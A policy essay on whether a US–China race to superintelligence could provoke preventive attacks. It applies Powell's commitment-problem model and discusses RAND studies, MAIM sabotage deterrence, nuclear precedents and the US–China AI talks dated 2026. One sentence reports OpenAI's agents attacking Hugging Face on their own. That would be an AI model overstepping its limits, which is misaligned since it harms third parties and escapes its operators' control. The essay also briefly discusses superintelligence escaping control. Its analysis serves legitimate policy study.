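Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) works out when a shift in power is too large for bargaining to prevent a war. The declining state compares what it can expect from fighting now with the best peaceful offer it could believe. The rising state can give up everything for the first year. After that it will concede no more than it would lose by fighting, whatever it promised earlier. In a simple case, where power shifts once, after a year, the declining state does better by attacking if

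*p*₀ − *d* > *w* + (1 − *w*) × (*p*₁ + *r*)

Here *p*₀ is the declining state's chance of winning a war today, and *p*₁ is its chance a year from now. The winner of a war takes everything at stake, and the first year accounts for a share *w* of that total. The harm from war is *d* for the declining state and *r* for the rising state, both measured as shares of the same total.

Suppose a state's chance of winning would fall from 40% to 5% within a year, and the first year accounts for 5% of the value at stake.

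| | Low-cost war | High-cost war |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost to each side | 5% | 25% |
| Value of fighting now | 40 − 5 = 35% | 40 − 25 = 15% |
| Best offer it could believe | 5 + 0.95 × (5 + 5) = 14.5% | 5 + 0.95 × (5 + 25) = 33.5% |
| Better choice | Attack | Wait |

Heavy losses from war discourage it by making fighting less attractive to the declining state and by making the rising state willing to concede more later to avoid a fight. With these figures, attacking stops being worthwhile once each side's losses from war reach about 15.5% of the value of what is at stake.

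The declining state also has to believe the shift is coming. If it thinks its position could either collapse or stay the same, and war would do little damage, attacking is the better choice only when it puts the chance of collapse above about 38%. A leader who especially fears foreign domination might attack at a lower probability.

If the declining state's losses from war would exceed 40% of the value of what is at stake, it would do better to give up everything than to fight. Losses from a nuclear exchange would exceed that threshold for almost any government. A government that understands this will attack only if it expects to keep the war limited. But a limited attack may not end the contest, as war does in Powell's model. A state that delays its rival by six months through sabotage may face the same decline six months later.

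### What leaders would have to believe

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a working paper for RAND, an American research institute, applies this kind of reasoning to AGI. According to *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), it considers what shift in power leaders expect, how well force would work, what losses it would bring, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. It finds that an attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever reaches AGI first.

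Powell's condition helps explain why these beliefs are so dangerous together. Explosive growth and military dominance would greatly weaken the laggard's position. Rapid change would leave little time to bargain, and a lasting advantage would mean the laggard couldn't recover by waiting. A government that expected to catch up within a year would have much less reason to fight. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise blame the danger of an all-out race on the expectation that the winner's advantage will be overwhelming and lasting.

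The variables look different from Washington and from Beijing:

- **The shift in power.** China has most to fear if it can't copy or steal American models quickly enough to keep up. The United States would have most to fear if China were about to overtake it, or to end an American monopoly.
- **How well force would work.** China seems to have few ways to hit the American mainland with conventional weapons, so it would probably have to rely on hackers and saboteurs. The United States has more long-range conventional weapons, but China could move its work to hidden sites.
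- **The cost.** Each country has enough nuclear weapons to make a large attack on the other extremely dangerous.
- **Whether conflict seems inevitable.** A leader who expects a war over Taiwan within a few years has less reason to preserve the peace now.

Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a preventive attack is more likely to be aimed at preserving a monopoly on AGI than at preventing one. A later version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both findings. The second finding differs from the usual picture of a desperate laggard attacking the leader. A state that already has AGI knows that the technology works and may have the stronger forces. If its chance of winning a war would fall from 95% to 50% as its rival caught up, then by Powell's condition it would do better to attack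 even if each side's losses from war equaled 15% of the value of what is at stake.

At least one American analyst has proposed that the United States consider striking Chinese data centres, possibly before China develops AGI. The analyst adds that officials would have to weigh the risk of a general war.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an exercise in which participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive American response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Fear of a rival could therefore weaken order at home even if no state attacked.

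Clark concludes from Burdette and Demelash's work that telling leaders how powerful AI could become, though normally advisable, may also give them a reason to attack. Keeping them ignorant would probably only postpone the problem.

### How far China would expect to fall

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, and call the resulting deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* divides their forecast into three claims and gives each a probability. The first is that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. Delaney means that the Communist Party would fall or that China would cease to be a great power.

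Delaney thinks there is about a 70% chance that China would expect this. A small American lead could grow quickly once AI was doing the research, and a takeoff lasting months or years would give Chinese intelligence time to notice. But influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that language models will lead to superintelligence. Even if spies described a new system accurately, their government might misjudge what it could do.

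China's nuclear weapons are a stronger reason for it not to expect disempowerment. Fearon argues that AGI could cancel nuclear deterrence only if it let its owner destroy an enemy's whole arsenal at once or stop nearly everything the enemy launched. His argument appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

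Fearon argues that an attacker trying to disarm a nuclear state would have to find and destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and bombers at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to work, and nobody could test the whole plan under real conditions. The defender could deploy decoys, move its forces at random, and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't stop a bomb already smuggled into the attacker's country.

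He gives the example of North Korea, which has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy but is quite secure from invasion because it has nuclear weapons. By this argument, even enormous economic growth would not give the United States a safe way to conquer China. Nuclear weapons would limit how far China's position could fall, which would reduce its reason to attack. If its chance of prevailing fell only from 40% to 30%, China would still do better to wait than to attack, even in the low-cost example.

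This is a good argument against fear of conquest, but China might still fear economic decline, foreign manipulation of its politics, or a superintelligence that nobody controls. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security by themselves. Delaney counts a superintelligence that escapes American control as another way for China to lose its power, and the threat of nuclear retaliation might not deter such a system the way it deters a government.

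Leaders would also have to share Fearon's confidence. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who wrote another paper in the collection, stresses that fear of a disarming strike can lead to war even if nobody could carry one out. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack.

### Whether an attack would achieve enough

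Delaney estimates a roughly 60% chance that, if the Chinese government expected to be disempowered, it would attack American AI and delay it by at least six months. The attacks he considers range from hacking data centres and hiring criminals to cut cables, through assassinating researchers and launching missile strikes, to nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere that would burn out electronics across much of the United States. He thinks China is much less likely to use the extreme methods than the mild ones.

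The commitment problem is central to his case for an attack. He finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do before gaining a decisive strategic advantage that would bind it afterwards. The United States could build its AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to create systems without that rule, but it may not want to constrain itself that much.

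Several things might still keep China from attacking. Its leaders could reasonably fear that an attack on American soil would escalate. They might also never see an obvious moment to act, because a developer can add computers and enlarge its training runs a little at a time. Bombing another country's civilian data centres would also be a radical change in Chinese policy, and China might make that change too late.

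Mueller adds that China's leaders may not want to stop American progress. They might let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, then copy or steal the results and expect to put them to better use. An attack would interrupt the research they hoped to copy. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, wrote in the same collection that leading AI companies were far from ready to stop a capable state from stealing their work. Anthropic's restricted clusters may change that, but they could also make sabotage more tempting. Katzke and Futerman warned of this risk from secrecy in general.

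If China does want to stop American AI research, both small and large attacks have drawbacks. A small act of sabotage may leave the United States unsure whom to punish, which makes it low-risk and hard to deter. But Mueller notes that an attack that is easy to hide may also have only a limited effect. An attack large enough to cripple American AI would be much harder to deny. Mueller thinks crippling it by force would take more than a few small attacks, while Delaney describes computing power as highly centralised and fairly easy to sabotage.

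Threatening to destroy China's data centres in retaliation might not deter it from attacking. Mueller notes that a state losing the race could gladly accept the loss of its own weaker AI programme if that let it destroy the leader's. He also cites Japan's 1941 attack on the United States as a case of a government starting a disastrous war because the peace on offer looked worse.

Finally, Delaney gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three figures gives about 25%, his estimate of the chance that sabotage and the threat of it will slow AI development by at least six months. The first two figures alone imply a 42% chance that China would attack and cause such a delay. All three imply about a 17% chance that China would do so and the United States would refuse to back down, which is the outcome most likely to lead to a wider war.

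These figures are one researcher's judgments, and they don't conflict with Burdette and Demelash's view that war is unlikely, because a successful hack would count towards the 42% if it delayed American AI by six months. That would hurt the Anthropic shareholder, but the courts and the stock exchange would probably stay open. The estimates also depend on each other more than multiplying them implies, because China would be less willing to attack if it expected the United States to fight.

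### Whether a faster race would be safer

Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the collection, thinks the greatest danger lies in the long, unclear period before full AGI, which she expects to last 15 to 30 years. During that time, governments will struggle to tell what their rivals have, what they intend and what they would not tolerate. She compares this with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba under similar uncertainty.

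Kreps argues that rapid progress could be safer than slow progress if rivals could follow it through published tests and measures of computing power. She also hopes AGI could help leaders predict how a rival would interpret a threat or a troop movement, so that fewer crises begin with a misunderstanding.

Her case for openness is stronger than her case for speed. In the low-cost example, a fall from 40% to 5% in one year makes attacking the better choice. If the same fall took ten years, the declining state would lose only 3.5 points a year and would never do better by attacking. The rising state could compensate it gradually, so neither would have to rely on one large promise. Openness doesn't remove the danger of a sudden shift. If the shift is large enough, accurate information about it may lead a government to attack.

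Brundage also considers rapid AI development dangerous. In September 2025 he predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He expects companies racing to reach that point to cut corners on safety and security, and warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it thought its nuclear deterrent was about to fail.

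The disagreement is partly about what causes wars. A shorter period of confusion should reduce the risk of war if governments fight mainly because they misjudge each other, but it raises the risk if they fight because they correctly foresee a loss that nobody can promise to compensate them for. An intelligence explosion could combine both dangers, since power would shift quickly while the best systems stayed hidden inside a few companies.

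### What states did about nuclear weapons

The closest historical test is how states treated rivals that were building nuclear weapons. A country that succeeded became much harder to attack, so its enemies had a reason to stop it beforehand. Some did, but more often they held back.

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and knew that the Soviet Union wanted the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American wartime bomb project, wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. President Truman's government never attempted such an attack. It had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948, and feared that Soviet troops would overrun western Europe in response. NSC 68, a 1950 strategy paper, said that a surprise attack probably would not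 make the Soviet Union surrender, and that many Americans would find it repugnant.

American officials also thought they had more time. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency still considered mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one that August. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons and let it lapse, which counts somewhat against the idea that a state with a monopoly is the most likely attacker. But few American leaders thought that keeping the monopoly would let them rule the world permanently, and a government that expected superintelligence to give it that power might choose differently.

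The two superpowers came closer to attacking China's nuclear programme. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet Union would act against the programme or accept American action, but Khrushchev showed little interest. A State Department study in 1964 concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack. That September President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked American strike, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

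In 1969, after Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. China already had nuclear weapons by then. The Soviet Union didn't attack, and it opened talks with China that autumn.

Israel decided differently in June 1981, when its aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad. It expected a nuclear-armed Iraq to threaten its existence, and it risked fairly little by attacking, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and was already fighting a war with Iran. That fits Powell's condition well. But after the raid Iraq built a larger, secret nuclear programme, and inspectors learned how far it had got only after the Gulf War of 1991. An attack on a country's best-known data centres might similarly push its AI research underground.

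*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, covers cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked another country's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Governments were more likely to attack or consider attacking if they had already fought the other country, if it was highly autocratic, or if the two had sharply different foreign policy interests. Most of the attacks came during wars already under way, such as the Second World War and the Iran-Iraq War.

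Nine more states built nuclear weapons after the United States, and nobody bombed any of them to stop them before they succeeded. That count leaves out countries whose enemies may have stopped them. Israel bombed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Iraq's nuclear sites were also attacked, and all three countries lacked nuclear weapons at the time. No state has bombed a nuclear-armed rival to stop a weapons programme, though the Soviet Union considered it.

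The record of how leaders responded to rivals' nuclear programmes suggests that they will accept a great deal of future danger to avoid a major war now. That makes an attack between the United States and China seem less likely, since both can retaliate with nuclear weapons. But most of these leaders expected a rival's bomb only to limit their power. They could also expect to deter the new nuclear state, as the superpowers deterred each other. A government that thought superintelligence would leave it defenceless would face a larger loss than any of them did. The record is therefore a better guide to the early part of this period than to the final months before superintelligence.

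### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

Data centres have already become military targets. In March 2026, during its war with the United States, Iran attacked Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Amazon said drones hit two facilities in the Emirates directly, and a strike close to one in Bahrain caused damage. The attacks damaged buildings and cut power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage.

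Amazon divides its cloud regions into separate zones so that customers can keep working if one fails. The attacks disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates. Many cloud services failed, and customers including banks and payment companies reported problems. The backup arrangements relied on the fact that accidents rarely hit two sites at once, but an enemy can target both.

Iranian media said the Bahrain attack was meant to find out how data centres supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. Iran did not claim to be stopping AGI, and these centres mainly served ordinary cloud customers in the region. The strikes show that a state at war will hit a private company's computers if it thinks they help its enemy, and that cheap drones can do serious damage. They are not evidence that a state at peace would start a war to prevent superintelligence.

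But an attack on AI may be most likely during a war that begins over something else, when the attacker has already accepted many of the losses and risks of fighting. Mueller notes that in a war over Taiwan, China or the United States might strike the other's AI industry to weaken it or force concessions. Delaney also thinks attacks on American AI would seem less outlandish once such a war had begun. Most past attacks on nuclear facilities happened during wars already under way.

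## Whether deterrence or agreement could keep the peace

A government that fears a rival's sprint to superintelligence can threaten to wreck the rival's project or seek a deal in which neither side sprints. The best-known plan based on threats is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. A state that expects sabotage should have less reason to make such a bid. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed MAIM in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer.

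### From spying to missiles

The sabotage would escalate in steps. Spies would first find out what a rival was building and where. Hackers or bribed employees might then secretly damage the rival's training runs, so that the finished model performed poorly and nobody was sure why. If that failed, the attacker could act openly, first hacking cooling systems and power plants, then firing missiles at the data centres. After that it could threaten targets unrelated to AI. Each step is riskier for the attacker than the last and gives the rival another chance to stop.

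Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the AI powers are already in this position, whether or not any government has adopted MAIM as policy. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) give reasons for this view in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. The largest data centres are too big and too hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would slow a company's research. Intelligence agencies and military hackers also don't need a special order to prepare, because getting into a rival's technology is their job even in quiet times.

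Governments would have to work deliberately on the rest of the plan. MAIM's supporters want them to explain which projects they would sabotage, agree on the steps of escalation, build data centres away from cities and eventually open them to inspection. They hope this would make deterrence more stable than an improvised readiness to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say deterrence only has to hold for some years, until states can check on each other reliably.

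### How the threat differs from nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation. During the Cold War each superpower kept submarines and missiles that could survive a surprise attack and strike back, so neither could expect to gain by striking first. A government that left its rival alone was fairly safe. MAIM instead threatens action against a project before it has hurt anybody, because by then it might be too late.

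Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and see an advantage in it. A victim of sabotage may never learn who did it, which would seriously weaken a threat to retaliate. This matters less for MAIM, because a developer that expects sabotage from somebody has less reason to build. But Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that nuclear deterrence worked during the Cold War because a first strike was futile, whereas MAIM would make first strikes a standing policy.

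Another objection is that losing a project to sabotage may be no worse than giving it up. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr make this argument in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), a RAND commentary quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja. Suppose a project costs 1 and success would be worth 10. If sabotage only stops the project, racing is still worthwhile unless sabotage works more than 90% of the time. If the racer also expects a punishment worth 5 when it fails, a 60% chance of successful sabotage is enough to deter it. MAIM therefore needs either very reliable sabotage or a further penalty that looks more like ordinary retaliation.

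Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend heavily on protection, and might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. If it ignored every warning, other states would at least know its intentions. These are fair reasons to expect a slower race, but Hendrycks and Khoja are vague about what anyone could do next to a nuclear power that kept racing despite the milder steps.

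They also compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which did go through similar steps. Around 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand of Iran's centrifuges. Over the next decade assassins killed several Iranian nuclear scientists. The airstrikes of June 2025 followed, and by March 2026 Iran and the United States were at war. Sabotage went on for about fifteen years without leading to a major war, and MAIM's supporters may not need much longer than that. But it didn't persuade Iran to give up its programme, and Iran, unlike China, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

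### Could anyone see a sprint in time?

A government that plans to sabotage a rival's AI project has to know when to act, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives several reasons why it might not. Governments can count chips and data centres, but AI also improves through better algorithms, which satellites can't photograph. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, having spent much less than American developers, senior officials from two US administrations said it had surprised them. At least a dozen American laboratories work on advanced models, some at several sites. A breakthrough at one of them could be in use before foreign analysts understood it, and a government might spread false information to seem further behind than it was.

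Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms, because real sprints are rare. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that a rival is sprinting. Analysts notice 80% of real sprints, but they also report a sprint in 10% of the years when there isn't one. An alarm would be right only about 30% of the time. If inspections cut the false reports to 1%, an alarm would be right about 81% of the time.

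Security that keeps out thieves can also keep out the spies who would have reported that no sprint was under way. The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with a milder form of this problem in 1972, when they promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and other means of checking their arms agreements. Satellites could count missile silos without giving the observer the missiles, but nobody yet has a way to look inside an AI company with as little risk of theft.

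Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that MAIM's inspections would improve visibility. A government that hadn't adopted MAIM could also attack on bad information, but one that had adopted it would have its weapons ready, officers watching for a signal and a public promise to keep. This would make a false alarm more dangerous unless inspections were already in place, and inspections need the rival's consent. Deterrence would therefore be least reliable at the start, when states had nothing else to rely on.

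### What would trigger an attack

Critics also complain that MAIM has no clear red line. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the red line is an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research in which large numbers of AI systems design the next generation. They would not object to AI that only assists human researchers.

One critic, David Abecassis, thinks a recursion could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. They add that states could agree on earlier red lines if they had to, and that a threat can work without an exact red line. For example, American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response but have never said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has yet brought down the American power grid.

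The comparison with the power grid is weak, because everyone would notice a national blackout, while outsiders may not notice a company handing its research over to AI bit by bit. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code while people direct the work. If people direct a little less each month, there may be no particular day when assisted research becomes autonomous, and two governments could honestly disagree about whether a company's research already had.

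### Whether sabotage would start the war

Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total power is the coercive act and that stopping it is self-defence. They expect opinion to shift towards their view as officials understand the danger, and point out that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930.

A state whose AI project is sabotaged decides whether to retaliate, and it probably won't see the sabotage as self-defence, even if other governments come to see it that way. If it believed it was only catching up, or training a model for its hospitals, it would see an unprovoked attack. Mazarr also thinks neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. And if superintelligence would let its owner block an attack, a developer that feared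 being attacked would have a reason to build it sooner.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that escalation is unavoidable if rational states race without cooperating. They suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting its rivals' models. They still think MAIM is better than leaving each government to work out its response alone in a crisis.

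States will probably spy on each other's AI projects and try some quiet sabotage, which would hurt the developers without starting a war. It is less clear that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage, would prevent war. Milder attacks may not stop a sprint to superintelligence, and harsher ones are acts of war. Clear warnings and inspections would help, but they could be just as useful in an agreement that didn't depend on sabotage.

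### Resilience instead of threats

In April 2026, Frelinger and Mueller proposed a strategy they call AGI Rideout. The idea comes from nuclear planning, where riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter new weapons that a rival built with AI. The priority is to avoid disaster however the AI race goes and to leave future leaders as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

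The strategy conflicts with MAIM over how well to protect data centres. Under MAIM, states should avoid protecting them so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation, because rivals can't deter a project they can't sabotage. The superpowers agreed to stay vulnerable in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited their missile defences so that each remained exposed to the other's retaliation. But the treaty left a country exposed only if it attacked first. MAIM would leave it exposed whenever a rival misread its intentions, so its leaders would find it much harder to agree. AI companies have already started adding protection, as Anthropic did with its restricted clusters.

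Resilience could remove the reason for a preventive attack. In the low-cost example of Powell's model, a state whose chance of winning a war would fall from 40% to 5% did better to attack at once. If defences against AI-built weapons kept its later chance above about 27%, it would do better to wait. But the defences have to be the weaker state's own. Protecting American data centres usefully makes a Chinese attack less likely to succeed, but it doesn't make China feel safer about its future. China might even attack before the protection was finished.

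Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, combines resilience with restraint. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development, and would use new capabilities with restraint. The United States would also improve its intelligence about foreign AI, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and prepare all of society for AI-driven attacks and accidents. Preparations would range from backup systems to training the public. The two governments could begin with dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon.

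Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, and his plan depends on this. AI might transform programming long before it does much for biology, and new discoveries would still need testing and manufacture. Neither country would then gain the power to subdue the other in a single month. Mazarr also reports that neither government yet seems to expect a sudden defeat. Most accounts say that Chinese experts see a long contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

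If he is right about the pace, his plan is clearly safer than MAIM. He concedes that leaders might act differently if they saw a single threshold ahead. They would then be most tempted to break a promise not to attack just when it was most needed, and neither side could hold the other to it. Resilience would still be worth having, because it doesn't depend on a rival's good faith. Much of it would also protect people from criminals and accidents.

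### When restraint pays

An agreement not to speed up AGI development will last only if each side prefers to keep it. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) examines when that is the case. In this RAND model, two countries each choose either a normal pace of development or a faster one that takes resources away from safety. The first to reach AGI gets *A*, and the other gets a smaller benefit, *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that holds back alone has a lower chance, *x*. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the added danger of misuse, war or losing control of the AI. The table shows each country's expected payoff, with country 1's first.

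| | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 accelerates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Country 1 holds back | ½*A* + ½*B*; ½*A* + ½*B* | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c*; (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* |
| Country 1 accelerates | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*; *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* | ½*A* + ½*B* − *c*; ½*A* + ½*B* − *c* |

A country that accelerates while the other holds back improves its chance of being first by ½ − *x*, and being first is worth *A* − *B* more than being second. Restraint is stable if the shared danger outweighs that gain:

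*c* > (½ − *x*) × (*A* − *B*)

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2. Each country expects 60 if both hold back, and 84 − *c* if it accelerates alone. When the danger *c* is 10, a country that accelerates alone expects 74, so both accelerate and each ends up with 50 instead of 60, which is a prisoner's dilemma. When *c* is 40, accelerating alone yields only 44, so each country does better to hold back as long as the other does.

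With these figures, restraint becomes stable when *c* passes 24, so the most direct way to achieve it is for both governments to see more danger in haste. Even if *c* stayed at 10, reducing the advantage from accelerating would also work, for example by raising *x* to 0.4, which a credible threat of sabotage might do. So would making second place nearly as good as first, for example by raising *B* to 70. The leader could promise to share the benefits of AGI, but the commitment problem makes such a promise hard to believe.

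Stable restraint also depends on trust, because in this model a country always does better to accelerate if it expects the other to. When *c* is 40, holding back is better only if a country thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to do the same. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the threshold was only 11%. Both sets of figures are invented, so the difference mainly shows how much the threshold depends on how dangerous leaders think a race would be. Abraham and colleagues therefore emphasize verification, which lets a country prove that it is holding back.

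In a second version of the model, the countries choose again in every round until someone reaches AGI, so they can punish a cheat by accelerating permanently. This example keeps the same figures, with *c* at 10, and assumes that each round lasts a year. It also assumes that a year of ordinary AI progress brings each country 5 if both hold back and 3 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone gets 8. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, a country can expect a total of 105 from keeping the deal and about 84 from cheating. If the chance is 50%, it can expect 65 from keeping the deal and 67.5 from cheating. A deal that holds while AGI seems ten years away can therefore collapse when it seems two years away, even if nobody has changed their mind about the danger.

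The model assumes that the two countries have the same information and the same stakes. In reality, the United States may think being first matters most, while China may be content to copy the winner and use AI more widely. That would weaken China's reason to race but also make an equal deal harder to define.

In June 2026, RAND published a more pessimistic set of models in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026). The first is a game in which cooperation brings the most economic growth but each country does better by sabotaging the other. Adding decisive new weapons, repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible once the game includes shared dangers that grow over time. The first game supports MAIM's claim that sabotage comes naturally to rivals, but the sabotage leaves both countries poorer and doesn't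 produce a stable peace. Root's models and those of Abraham and colleagues differ on whether repetition helps, but in both studies shared danger makes cooperation possible.

American leaders don't yet talk as if that danger outweighed the prize. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes President Trump telling reporters in November that "whoever wins SI wins". SI, short for super intelligence, is his administration's name for all AI. In the model's terms, he was describing a very large gap between *A* and *B*.

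### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump said this just after agreeing to cooperate. American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese Vice-Premier, He Lifeng, led another round of AI talks alongside trade negotiations. The Chinese state account, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), describes the exchanges as candid and constructive. After Xi Jinping visited the White House later that week, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical, though the Chinese one says "AI" where the American one says "SI".

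The dialogue commits the two sides to little more than further meetings. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the governments set the next round for November 27. Bessent said on November 10 that he expected them to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could help, because officials who understand each other's tests are less likely to misread a result, but it doesn't oblige anyone to delay a model that fails a test.

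The incident channel is more practical. If American AI agents attacked a Chinese bank on their own, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Washington could use the channel to tell Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack. The hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963 worked this way. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, Washington used it to tell Moscow that the aircraft leaving American carriers were only going to investigate.

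A channel is useful only if the other side answers and believes what it hears. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said publicly who will staff the AI channel or what must happen after an alert. The published statements also don't require a government to report a sprint, which its leaders might not regard as an incident.

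Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Their understanding that humans should take part in military decisions made with AI is only spoken. Bessent announced it the next day and said it also bars AI from acting alone in major military operations. But Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions keeping AI under human control and doesn't mention limits on military systems. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would cover far more, which makes it harder to define.

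Bessent's words could mean that a human must confirm each strike, or that a general could approve a whole campaign and let AI choose every target. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Even human approval of each strike may be a weak safeguard. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, warns that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless governments set clear limits.

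The understanding could still reduce the risk of war. If both armies kept to it, a software error would be less likely to start a battle before any official knew about it. But it does not limit how fast either country develops AI, so a government could rush to build superintelligence without breaking any promise made in Shenzhen, as long as a human gave the military orders.

### The chip restrictions

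The new American chip restrictions have more force than any of these understandings, because companies have to obey them. In November the Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese organisations renting advanced chips in data centres abroad, which had let them use hardware they couldn't buy. The H200 is the best Nvidia processor Chinese buyers can get with an American export licence. According to TechRadar, Bessent said Chinese buyers were ordering few H200s as China tried to build its own supply, and that he thought China was probably many years behind.

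These restrictions could help or harm the peace. If they slow China down, the United States has a longer lead and could use some of the extra time to work on safety. But a longer lead also gives China more reason to fear the future, which strengthens its motive for sabotage or war. The United States could use the lead to bargain, for example by easing the restrictions in return for inspections, but Bessent speaks of staying ahead and says the military understanding has nothing to do with the competition.

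The restrictions may also make verification harder. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that chips could report their locations, which can be roughly estimated from how quickly the chips answer signals from computers in known places. American companies can build this feature into the chips they sell. But as China moves to its own chips, foreign inspectors would need China's help to count them, and China would have less to lose if the United States cut off supplies.

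A full agreement would probably take years. If AI talks began in September 2026 and took as long as the first US–Soviet arms limitation talks, they would produce an agreement in March 2029. By then superintelligence might seem close enough to tempt both sides to cheat, as in the repeated RAND game.

Governments could make smaller promises sooner. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile tests. The United States and China could do the same for very large training runs, and for switching a big data centre from serving customers to research. Honest notices would make ordinary work less likely to be mistaken for a secret sprint, though a government planning such a sprint would not give notice.

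## Whether governments and AI developers would stay within the law

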